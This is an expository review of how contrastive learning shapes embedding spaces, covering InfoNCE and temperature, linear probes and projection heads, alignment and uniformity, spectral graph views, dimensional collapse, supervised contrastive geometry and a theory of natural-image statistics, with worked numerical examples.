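# Interpreting the structure that contrastive learning builds into embeddings

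## Contrastive learning and what it means to interpret an embedding

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing inputs. The network receives some inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph, and others that don't, and training adjusts its weights until it places related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. The photographs don't need labels. The method spread through computer vision around 2020, and it is now also used in biology, physics and climate science, as Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues note in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026). The resulting space is often orderly enough for a person to interpret. For example, cats might lie in one region, with coat colour changing along some direction within it. People use that order to draw conclusions about the data, whatever produced the data, and the model, and these conclusions need different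 kinds of evidence.

The encoder is the network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. The embedding space is the space of all such vectors. Most contrastive methods scale embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, so they all lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction. The methods then compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Rotating the whole sphere leaves these angles, and therefore the similarities, unchanged. The loss therefore gives no single coordinate a meaning of its own, so an interpretation of the space has to rest on directions, distances and clusters.

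### Where the pairs come from

A positive pair is two inputs that training treats as related. A negative sample is an input that training treats as unrelated to the one it is compared with. The system's designer decides which inputs count as related, usually by a simple rule.

For images, positive pairs are often made by altering copies of the same image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, which takes a batch of N photographs and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The two variants of one photograph are a positive pair, and the other 2(N−1) variants in the batch are the negatives. With 8,192 photographs in a batch, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. Some of these will show the same kind of thing as the anchor, such as another cat, but the loss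 still pushes them away from it.

Pairs can also come from different moments in the same sequence. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) encoded speech into one vector for every 10 milliseconds, summarised the past in a context vector, and trained the network to pick out the true vector up to 12 steps ahead from among wrong ones. The fine shape of a sound wave helps little over such a gap, but slower features such as the phoneme, the intonation and the voice persist. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) adapts the method to agents that learn by trial and error and makes the predictions depend on the agent's future actions.

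The two items in a pair can also be different kinds of data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to produce CLIP. A batch of N pairs allows N² matchings between images and texts, of which only N are real. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which allowed more than a billion matchings. Training raises the similarity of the real matchings and lowers that of the rest, so that each image is most similar to its own caption and each caption to its own image. Because text and images share one space, CLIP can label a photograph with no further training. The user embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each candidate label and picks the label whose sentence is most similar to the image.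 On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, this method reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the collection's 1.28 million training examples.

### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR, CLIP and the speech model all minimise some version of one contrastive objective, which van den Oord and colleagues named InfoNCE. For a single input, the anchor, the form with cosine similarities is

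$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(s_j^{-}/\tau)}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, and $s_j^{-}$ is the similarity between the anchor and the $j$-th of $M$ negatives. The temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity, which sets how sharply the loss compares them. The exponential makes each term positive and stretches the differences. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the anchor's positive among the $M+1$ candidates. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Training averages the penalty over all anchors.

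Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarities 0.1 and −0.2. At temperature 0.5, the exponents are 1.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and their exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67. The positive gets a softmax probability of 6.05/7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is about 0.27. At temperature 0.1, the exponents are 9, 1 and −2, the positive's probability is 0.9996, and the loss is about 0.0004. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so a lower loss at a lower temperature doesn't indicate a better embedding.

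The temperature changes how heavily the loss weights negatives that are almost as similar as the positive. Suppose the first negative's similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.8, close to the positive's. The loss rises from 0.27 to 0.66 at temperature 0.5, but from 0.0004 to 0.31 at temperature 0.1, an increase of several hundred times. At a low temperature, nearly all of the training signal comes from the negatives that are hardest to tell from the positive. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07.

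The numerator rewards alignment (positive pairs lying close together), and the denominator favours uniformity (embeddings spreading evenly over the sphere). A result from van den Oord and colleagues describes what the balance amounts to. They showed that the score which minimises the loss, here $\exp(s/\tau)$, is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

that is, to how much more often the candidate $x$ turns up as a partner of the anchor $c$ than it turns up in general. A candidate that the pairing rule joins to the anchor ten times as often as chance would do should get ten times the score of one that it joins at the chance rate. An ideal contrastive embedding is in this sense a compressed record of which inputs go together. Real embeddings fall short of the ideal, partly because cosines run only from −1 to 1: at temperature 0.5 the highest possible score is about 55 times the lowest,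 however lopsided the true frequencies are.

The formula above does not describe methods that train without negative samples. BYOL and SimSiam train on positive pairs alone, while Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise redundancy between coordinates.

### Linear probes and the choice of layer

The most common tool for interpreting an embedding is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The experimenter freezes the encoder, collects embeddings $h$ of inputs with known labels, and fits the weights $W$ and bias $b$ of a linear classifier, $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the labels. High accuracy on new inputs means that the labels can be predicted well from weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates.

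A probe's accuracy has to be compared with baselines, as the speech model shows. A linear probe identified which of 41 speech sounds was present with 64.6% accuracy. The same architecture with full supervision reached 74.6%, so the contrastive embedding did well. But an untrained network with random weights already reached 27.6%, where uniform guessing would give 2.4%, so training does not account for all of the 64.6%. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) makes the general point that a probe's success may come from the probe's own capacity, from the architecture, or from information that was already easy to read from the input. A linear probe can also underestimate what an embedding contains. When van den Oord and colleagues gave the probe one hidden layer, accuracy rose to 72.5%. Much of what the linear probe had missed was therefore in the embedding, but in a form that a weighted sum could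 not extract.

How well a linear probe works also depends on how the feature is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a GPT-style model, not a contrastive one, trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes on the same network that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

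In contrastive models, the choice of layer needs particular care because of the projection head. SimCLR's encoder produces a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers. The head, a small network with one hidden layer, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, and the loss compares the $z$ vectors. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep $h$, because linear probes on $h$ beat linear probes on $z$ by more than 10 percentage points. Their explanation is that the loss drives $z$ to ignore whatever differs between two variants of one photograph, and that the head removes most of this information, so $h$ retains more of it.

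They checked this by adding rotation to the alterations and training a small network to predict how far each image had been turned. The network was right 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% of the time from $z$, where guessing would give 25%. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers in this test, so the difference does not come from $z$ being smaller than $h$. Whether the model represents orientation therefore depends on which of the two layers you read.

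Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, found the same pattern in a smaller SimCLR model. The accuracy of linear probes for the object's category fell from 52.27% before the head to 37.55% after it. A nonlinear probe also lost accuracy, but its lead over the linear one nearly doubled, from 3.19 to 6.01 points. This suggests that the head erases some information and makes some harder for a linear probe to read. These figures come from a single training run of 50 epochs, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size.

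Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, offer a theory of why the head helps. Write $Y$ for the labels of some later task, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the vectors before and after the head, $R$ for the training target, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells about another. They prove that

$$I(Y;Z_1) \ge I(R;Y) - \big[\,I(Z_1;Z_2) - I(Z_1;R)\,\big]$$

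and infer that a good head passes on what the loss needs and little else. The inequality carries less weight than it seems to. In their own model $I(Z_1;R)$ can never exceed $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, so the right-hand side never rises above $I(R;Y)$, and $I(R;Y)$ is a floor for $I(Y;Z_1)$ whatever the head does. The better support is experimental: across heads of different depths and widths, their estimates of the bound correlated strongly with accuracy on the later task.

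CLIP, by contrast, has only a linear projection at the end of each encoder. Its users keep this projection because CLIP labels an image by comparing the projected image and sentence vectors, which are the same vectors that the loss trained.

### Three kinds of claim

Chaudhry illustrates the head with a cat's coat colour, and the same example can also show how much we can claim when we interpret an embedding. Suppose someone trains an encoder on photographs of cats, using two crops of the same photograph as each positive pair and leaving the colours unchanged. Suppose also that a linear probe then predicts coat colour from the embedding with high accuracy.

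This might support the claim that colour was a good cue for finding the partner, because the pairing rule joined images that share their colours. That claim can be checked without the network. Chen and colleagues plotted the pixel intensities of different crops and found that crops of one photograph have similar distributions, and that these histograms are enough to tell photographs apart. The probe alone would have been poor evidence for the claim, because information can stay in the embedding even when it doesn't help to identify the partner. SimCLR's usual training distorts colours, yet a small network could still tell from $h$ whether an image had been turned to greyscale, with 99.3% accuracy against 80% for guessing.

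A stronger claim is that the direction found by the probe tracks a latent factor, a hidden quantity that produced the data, here the pigment in the cat's fur. But the lamp in the room and the camera's settings also tinted both crops, and the probe could succeed on ordinary photographs even if the embedding mixed all three. To separate them, the experimenter needs either pictures in which fur and lighting vary independently or a proof of identifiability, which means that training can fix the latent factors up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation. Zaliaduonis and colleagues distinguish an "invariance" account of contrastive learning, in which the embedding drops whatever counts as a nuisance, from a "recovery" account, in which the encoder undoes the process that generated the data. They favour recovery, but only under conditions on how the positive pairs vary, and a high probe score does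 not show that those conditions hold.

Then there are claims about behaviour, which concern what a model's outputs depend on. An encoder without its head outputs nothing but embeddings, so the claim has to name a system that uses them. Say it is a classifier of cat breeds. Coat colour may be perfectly readable in the embedding while the classifier gives that direction no weight. Probing, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use", and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise urge care over what the mere presence of information licenses. The direct test is an intervention: shift the embedding along the colour direction, leave everything else alone, and see whether the predicted breed changes. (Steering vectors, which researchers compute from a language model's activations on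 contrasting prompts and add back to alter its output, are an intervention of this sort and have nothing to do with contrastive training.)

Chen and colleagues suspected that networks exploit colour as a shortcut when cropping is the only alteration. In support, they found that increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. This is good evidence about how to train an encoder, but because it compares encoders trained differently, it doesn't show whether any one classifier built on them would change its answer if the cat changed colour.

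## Mathematical results on the shape of the embedding space

For several contrastive losses, theorists have worked out which arrangement of embeddings minimizes the loss. These results matter for interpreting a trained encoder because some of the structure in an embedding space comes from the loss, the temperature or the mix of the training data, and would be there whatever the inputs depicted. All the proofs simplify the problem, and many assume that the encoder can place any input anywhere on the sphere, so they describe the arrangement that would be optimal better than the one training produces.

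### The best possible similarity

It takes only a few steps to derive why the best InfoNCE score is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$. Among $N$ candidates, the positive comes from $p(x \mid c)$ and the others come from $p(x)$. If the positive sits in position $i$, the probability of drawing this particular set of candidates is $p(x_i \mid c)$ times the product of $p(x_l)$ over all the other positions. Bayes' rule divides that by the sum of the same expression over every position. Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the $p(x_l)$ then leaves

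$$P(i \mid x_1,\dots,x_N,c) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j} p(x_j \mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

No classifier can have a lower expected loss than one that outputs exactly these probabilities. InfoNCE's own probabilities match them for every set of candidates when

$$\frac{s^{*}(c,x)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} + k(c)$$

The term $k(c)$ can be any number that depends on the anchor alone, because adding the same amount to every candidate's exponent multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The derivation comes from van den Oord and colleagues, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) writes out the extra term. The optimum does not contain $N$, so if the encoder can reach it, it is the same with one negative as with 16,000.

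Because $k(c)$ can differ between anchors, the ideal scores rank the candidates for one anchor but aren't comparable across anchors. If a single encoder embeds both members of a pair and the pairing is symmetric, swapping anchor and candidate changes neither the similarity nor the ratio, so $k$ must be the same for every anchor. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier, 2026) proves this for a more general loss.

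The average log ratio over positive pairs is the mutual information between anchor and partner, and van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log N$ minus the loss is a lower bound on it. Contrastive learning is therefore often described as maximising mutual information. But the loss is never negative, so the bound can't exceed $\log N$. For one of CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs that is 15 bits, and two crops of a photograph probably share far more. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator of mutual information and proposes a small change to the loss that makes the density ratios consistent. The change improved the estimates of mutual information but left the quality of the self-supervised embeddings unchanged, so a more accurate estimate of the ratio doesn't by itself make a better embedding.

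### A case with two inputs

Suppose the data contain only two inputs, $a$ and $b$. Each makes up half of the data, and the pairing rule joins each to itself 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. For the anchor $a$, the ratio for $a$ itself is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the ratio for $b$ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Subtracting one ideal score from the other removes $k$:

$$\frac{s(a,a) - s(a,b)}{\tau} = \ln 1.6 - \ln 0.4 = \ln 4$$

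Embeddings of unit length have a cosine of 1 with themselves, so $s(a,b) = 1 - \tau \ln 4$. For the same data, the best cosine between $a$ and $b$ is about 0.86 (an angle of 31°) at temperature $\tau = 0.1$ and about 0.31 (72°) at $\tau = 0.5$.

An absolute cosine therefore depends on the temperature as well as the data. If two cell types have a cosine of 0.86 in one model and 0.31 in another, we can't conclude that the first model treats them as more alike. In this example, subtracting the cosine from 1 and dividing by the temperature gives ln 4 for both models. This conversion fails at temperatures above about 1.44, because $1 - \tau \ln 4$ drops below −1 and the encoder can do no better than put $a$ and $b$ at opposite poles.

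The example also depends on the two inputs being equally common. Let $a$ make up 90% of the data and $b$ only 10%, with $b$ still paired with itself 80% of the time and the temperature still at 0.1. The ideal cosine between $a$ and $b$ is then 0.64 with $b$ as the anchor and 0.84 with $a$ as the anchor. Cosine is symmetric, so it can't take both values, and with many negatives the loss is lowest at about 0.72. Such conflicts are common in real data and are another reason why embeddings fall short of the ideal.

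With two separate encoders, as in CLIP, an image and its caption need not have a cosine similarity of 1. The optimum then fixes only the differences between cosines, which allows a modality gap, the separation between image embeddings and text embeddings.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave formulas for the two tendencies in the loss. Write $f(x)$ for the unit-length embedding of $x$. Their alignment loss is the average distance between positive pairs, raised to some power $\alpha > 0$:

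$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}$$

Their uniformity loss takes two inputs at random from the data and penalises them for lying close together, with $t > 0$ setting how quickly the penalty fades with distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}$$

Lower is better for both. The exponential penalty reaches its minimum only when the embeddings are spread evenly over the whole sphere. Minimising the average cosine between the embeddings of random inputs would not guarantee this, because any arrangement whose embeddings average to zero reaches the minimum, including one with half the data at each pole.

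They then proved what happens to InfoNCE as the number of negatives $M$ grows. After subtracting $\log M$, which would otherwise grow without limit, the loss converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\, e^{f(x^{-})^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is lowest exactly when the two members of every positive pair have the same embedding. If perfectly uniform encoders exist, only they minimise the second term. The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many negatives.

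Improving one term often worsens the other. In the two-input example, perfect alignment would put $a$ and $b$ on the same point, because the rule sometimes pairs them, while uniformity would move them apart. The two terms balance when the cosine is $1-\tau\ln 4$. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the alignment loss from 0.06 to 0.28 (with $\alpha = 2$) and lowers the uniformity loss from −0.24 to −0.63 (with $t = 2$), although each embedding is optimal for its temperature. Wang and Isola also point out that no encoder can be perfect on both counts with a finite collection of photographs. Perfect alignment maps each photograph to a single point, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere.

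As evidence that real training tends toward this result, they trained encoders with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted the embeddings on a circle. The contrastive encoder spread the images more evenly than an untrained encoder or one trained on labels, and it kept positive pairs close together. Encoders trained directly on the two formulas did about as well on later tasks as those trained on the contrastive loss, and sometimes better.

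What the limit theorem can't explain is why an embedding space has readable regions. Take an encoder that is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, and swap the patch of sphere that holds some of the cats with an equally large patch that holds lorries. Every positive pair still coincides and the spread is still even, so the loss hasn't changed. Any reason for cats to lie near other cats has to come from somewhere else, either from overlap among the positive pairs or from the encoder's architecture. (Proofs that an embedding recovers latent factors need further assumptions, about how the data arose.)

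### Embeddings as eigenvectors of a graph

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) starts from the overlap among the pairs. It defines a graph whose nodes are all the altered images that the augmentations could produce from any photograph in the population, not only from the training set. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a random photograph, altered twice at random, yields $x$ and $x'$. Images of two French bulldogs that look nothing alike may have no edge between them, but a chain of intermediate bulldog images, each overlapping with the next, can still connect them. A crop of a husky and a crop of a Birman cat are almost never linked this way.

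Write $w_x$ for the total weight of the edges at $x$, which is also how often $x$ turns up. HaoChen and colleagues replace InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^{+}}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,x^{-}}\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x^{-}))^{2}\big]$$

Here $x^{+}$ is a partner of $x$, $x^{-}$ is an unrelated input, and $f(x)$ need not have length 1. Up to a constant that doesn't involve $f$, this loss equals

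$$\sum_{x,x'} w_x w_{x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{w_x w_{x'}} - f(x)^{\top}f(x')\right)^{2}$$

The fraction inside the bracket is the ratio from the InfoNCE derivation. InfoNCE fits the logarithm of this ratio with a cosine divided by the temperature, and the spectral loss fits the ratio itself with an inner product.

Finding the best fit with only $k$ dimensions is a classical linear algebra problem, solved using the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. The eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, form the columns of a new matrix, and the embedding of $x$ is row $x$ of this matrix divided by $\sqrt{w_x}$. Any rotation of the embeddings fits equally well.

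In the two-input example, this matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.6, and the recipe gives $f(a) = (1, 0.775)$ and $f(b) = (1, -0.775)$. The inner product of $f(a)$ with itself is 1.6 and with $f(b)$ is 0.4, as they should be. Only the second coordinate differs between the inputs. The best one-dimensional embedding would give both inputs the value 1, so it could not distinguish them. Similarly, in large graphs the leading eigenvectors separate groups with few links between them, and a space with too few dimensions loses the finer divisions first.

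This leads to a guarantee for linear probes. Let $\alpha$ be the error of the best possible classifier that sees only one altered image and has to name the original's class. Next, cut the graph into $i$ parts so that the part which leaks the largest share of its edge weight to the others leaks as little as possible, and call that share $\rho_i$. If the embedding has $k$ dimensions, at least twice the number of classes, and minimises the spectral loss, then the best linear probe has an error of at most about

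$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^{2}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Classes are easy to read off the embedding when augmentation rarely confuses them and when the graph has no more than about $k/2$ natural clusters. Leaving the hidden factors aside, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.1$ would give a bound of 1%, while $\rho = 0.01$ would give 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

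HaoChen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be tiny and $\rho$ much larger, and they prove lower bounds on $\rho$ for idealised data. Nobody knows either value for real photographs, because the population graph is far too large to measure. The proof also assumes that some network in the chosen family reaches the minimum of their loss. It applies to that loss rather than InfoNCE, though in their experiments encoders trained with the two losses were of similar quality.

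Another difficulty is that the graph of an actual training set has almost no edges between different photographs, because two photographs hardly ever yield the same crop. The encoder has to connect them by giving similar images similar embeddings, and its architecture determines which images count as similar. The spectral account supports interpreting clusters as groups of inputs connected through chains of augmentations, but it gives individual coordinates no more meaning than InfoNCE does.

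### Dimensional collapse

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that a trained encoder can leave some directions almost unused, although uniformity alone would lead it to use them all. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, took the 128-number vectors that come out of the projection head, and computed the singular values of their covariance matrix. These values measure how much the vectors vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions. Several were practically zero, so the vectors lay almost entirely in a lower-dimensional subspace, a condition known as dimensional collapse. Earlier work had seen it in methods without negatives, and one might have expected negatives to prevent it.

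Jing and colleagues proved that two separate mechanisms can cause it, both in linear networks. In a network with a single weight matrix $W$, training changes the weights at the rate

$$\dot{W} = W\,(\hat{\Sigma}_0 - \hat{\Sigma}_1)$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}_0$ is a weighted measure of how much different inputs vary along each direction and $\hat{\Sigma}_1$ measures how much the augmentations vary. Where the inputs differ more than the augmentations disturb them, the weights grow. Where the augmentations disturb more, the weights decay exponentially and the direction disappears. For a linear encoder of cat photographs, colour distortion stronger than the natural differences between coats would remove coat colour. The proof holds the bracket fixed, although it changes during real training.

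The other mechanism requires a second layer but not strong augmentation. When two weight matrices are multiplied together, training aligns their directions. The strength of the first matrix along a shared direction, $\sigma_1$, then grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma_1\sigma_2^{2}$, where $\sigma_2$ is the strength of the second matrix along that direction. If the two strengths are equal, a direction that starts ten times weaker has a relative growth rate a hundred times lower. By the time training stops, the strong directions have grown much larger, while the weak ones have barely changed. The weak directions are not zero, however, and longer training could enlarge them.

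When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projection head, the encoder's output collapsed, but it didn't when they trained with one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a review, likewise describes various degrees of collapse after the head and none before it, across methods. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the head discards information, and it means that $z$ can vary in fewer independent ways than it has coordinates.

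In *A Principled Framework for Multi-View Contrastive Learning*, Koromilas, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to SimCLR's loss. The positive pair appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, so the term meant to spread embeddings out also pushes the pair apart. They propose a loss that separates pulling pairs together from spreading embeddings out, and that compares several altered copies of each image at once. They report that it largely avoids the collapse with five or more copies.

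### When labels define the pairs

Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to form the pairs, treating any two images of the same class as a positive pair and images of different classes as negatives. *The Details Matter* (2022) recounts that in 2021 Graf and colleagues derived the optimum of SupCon, the standard loss for this method. At that optimum, all images of one class land on a single point, and the class points form a regular simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other. Two classes sit at opposite poles, three form an equilateral triangle, and in general the cosine between any two of $C$ classes is $-1/(C-1)$, or about −0.11 for ten classes.

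The log ratio explains both parts of this result. With $C$ balanced classes, an anchor pairs with every image of its own class $C$ times as often as chance would predict, so the ideal similarity is the same for all of them. It never pairs with an image of another class, so the ratio there is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Cosine similarity is bounded below, so the classes end up as far apart as the sphere allows.

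An ideal SupCon embedding would therefore contain only the information in the labels. Cats would be exactly as far from dogs as from lorries. A sleeping cat and a jumping cat would have the same embedding, which is known as class collapse. If a real SupCon embedding shows breeds within the cat cluster, or places dogs nearer to cats than to lorries, that structure exists because the network didn't reach the optimum. It may still be informative, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it is.

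The result assumes classes of equal size, enough dimensions to hold the simplex, and an encoder able to produce any arrangement. *The Details Matter* argues that full collapse is undesirable and adds a loss term that pushes images of the same class apart. Embeddings trained this way did better on tasks that depend on differences within a class, with gains of up to 4.4 percentage points in recognising subclasses after training on broad classes. In these embeddings, common subclasses formed tight clusters while rare ones were scattered. How tightly a group clusters may therefore reflect how common it was in training as well as how similar its members are.

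Unequal class sizes also distort the distances between classes. Vock and colleagues prove that SupCon still has a unique optimum, up to rotation and reflection, and that each class still collapses to a point, at any temperature and with finitely many samples. But the cosine between two classes depends on how many examples each has, and the smaller classes end up closer together. If a medical encoder trained with SupCon places two rare diseases side by side, their closeness may not reflect shared biology, because the theorem predicts the same placement for any two diseases that are equally rare.

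### Which target geometries are possible

SupCon weights each pair 1 or 0. Vock and colleagues study a version of InfoNCE in which the designer gives every pair of inputs a weight $w_{ij}$ for how similar they ought to be. Provided all the weights are positive, the loss reaches its theoretical minimum exactly when each similarity, divided by the temperature, equals $\log w_{ij}$ plus a constant. Writing $d_{ij} = -\log w_{ij}$ for the dissimilarity, and given enough samples and a limit on the rank of the table of dissimilarities, this becomes

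$$\cos(z_i,z_j) = 1 - \tau d_{ij}$$

Training thus resembles an old problem in geometry, that of finding points whose distances from each other match a given table. For some tables, no such points exist. For embeddings on a sphere, the theorem requires that points with squared distances $d_{ij}$ exist, lie on a sphere of radius at most $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$, and fit in the available dimensions. If these conditions hold, the best embedding is unique up to rotation and reflection. Otherwise, no embedding reaches the minimum, and the trained one is a compromise.

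The simplest case is a softened SupCon, in which pairs from different classes get a small weight $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. Classes still collapse to points, and the cosine between any two classes is $1 + \tau\ln\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$ this is $1 - \tau\ln 4$, the answer from the two-input example, where the ratio for the other input was a quarter of the ratio for the same one. Class sizes no longer affect the distances, and simulations with ten classes of very different sizes confirmed this. The temperature can't be too high, however. The general theorem gives a ceiling of $C/((C-1)\ln(1/\varepsilon))$, which for two classes and $\varepsilon = 1/4$ is the 1.44 found earlier. (The paper's corollary prints this formula with $C$ and $C-1$ exchanged, which would wrongly rule out a temperature of 0.5.)

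When labels are continuous, such as a patient's age, a contrastive method can have a target that its embeddings cannot reach. A method called y-Aware sets the weights to $\exp(-\|y_i-y_j\|^{2})$, where $y$ is the label, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats them as points on a sphere. Its target requires straight-line distances between embeddings to be proportional to differences in age. Patients aged 20, 40 and 60 would then have to lie on one straight line, but a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points. Vock and colleagues prove that y-Aware can reach its minimum only if the labels lie on a sphere. A curved or uneven age axis in such an embedding may therefore be a product of the method and have no biological meaning. The incompatibility disappears if labels and embeddings are both compared by ordinary distance, or if both are compared by cosine similarity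 with a low enough temperature and enough dimensions.

A test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared the learned arrangement with the predicted one. Ten equidistant classes need nine dimensions, and the match improved as dimensions were added up to nine, where it reached about 0.9 on a scale on which 1 is perfect. When the weights combined the digit's class with the thickness and slant of its strokes, the predicted arrangement needed eleven dimensions. A two-dimensional embedding preserved distances within each digit fairly well (0.93) but distances across the whole map poorly (0.46). Other two-dimensional maps of embeddings can also misrepresent the overall layout even when they place nearby points accurately.

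The theorems assume that the table of weights is known. In self-supervised training such as SimCLR, the augmentations define that table only implicitly, and Vock and colleagues do not determine what it contains. The proofs also cover only the positions of the points, not whether a given network can produce them.

### A theory for natural images

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) ask roughly what the table contains for photographs. Two facts puzzled them. The usual augmentations, such as cropping, colour changes and blur, have little to do with recognising objects, yet they yield embeddings that are good for it. Encoders trained on images of random noise, which contain no objects, also do surprisingly well on real photographs.

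The theory rests on stationarity, which means that images, averaged over a large collection, have the same statistics at every position. Any image is a sum of sinusoidal waves of different frequencies and orientations. By a known theorem, as stationary images get larger, the strengths of nearly all these waves approach a Gaussian distribution and become pairwise independent. Histograms for CIFAR-10 and for artificial noise came close to this, although the two kinds of image look entirely different.

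A second Gaussian assumption concerns the embeddings. Torralba and Weiss show that if the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and the batch is infinitely large, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, a loss with one term for alignment and another that depends only on the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The second term is lowest when the embeddings are white, meaning they vary equally in all directions. Other work has reported that contrastive embeddings are approximately Gaussian. In Torralba and Weiss's experiments, the two losses led to the same representations.

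With mild augmentations, namely a crop that wraps around the image's edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and an idealised blur, they can write down an optimal embedding. Each coordinate measures the power of one wave and divides it by that wave's average power in the collection:

$$y_i(x) = \frac{|x^{F}[k_i]|^{2}}{g(k_i)}$$

Here $x^{F}[k_i]$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k_i$ in the image $x$, and $g(k_i)$ is its average power. The vector is then rescaled to length 1. Shifting an image moves its waves without changing their power, so the crop has no effect, and neither do the other two alterations, for similar reasons. The division makes every coordinate vary equally. But any set of frequencies below the blur's cut-off works equally well, so there is no reason for this embedding to be good at recognising anything.

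Adding noise to the crops breaks the tie. The best weights for a simple network (one layer of filters, then squaring, averaging over the image and a linear layer) still measure sinusoids, but now only at particular frequencies. Boosting weak frequencies evens out the variance, but noise drowns them out more easily than strong ones. A procedure called waterfilling allocates a fixed budget in small steps, each to the frequency where it lowers the loss most. In photographs, power falls steadily as frequency rises, so most of the budget goes to the middle range. The network therefore ignores most frequencies and equalises the rest, which amounts to a partial whitening. This solution depends on the images only through their average power spectrum, regardless of what they show.

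To test the theory, Torralba and Weiss trained such networks, with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, on six sets of synthetic images and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With cropping as the only augmentation, the filters became sinusoids on every dataset. Most other simple augmentations also produced sinusoids. Networks trained on synthetic images recognised real images better when the power spectra of the two were more similar, as the theory predicts. Sinusoidal filters in the first layer of such a network are therefore not evidence that it has learned anything about objects.

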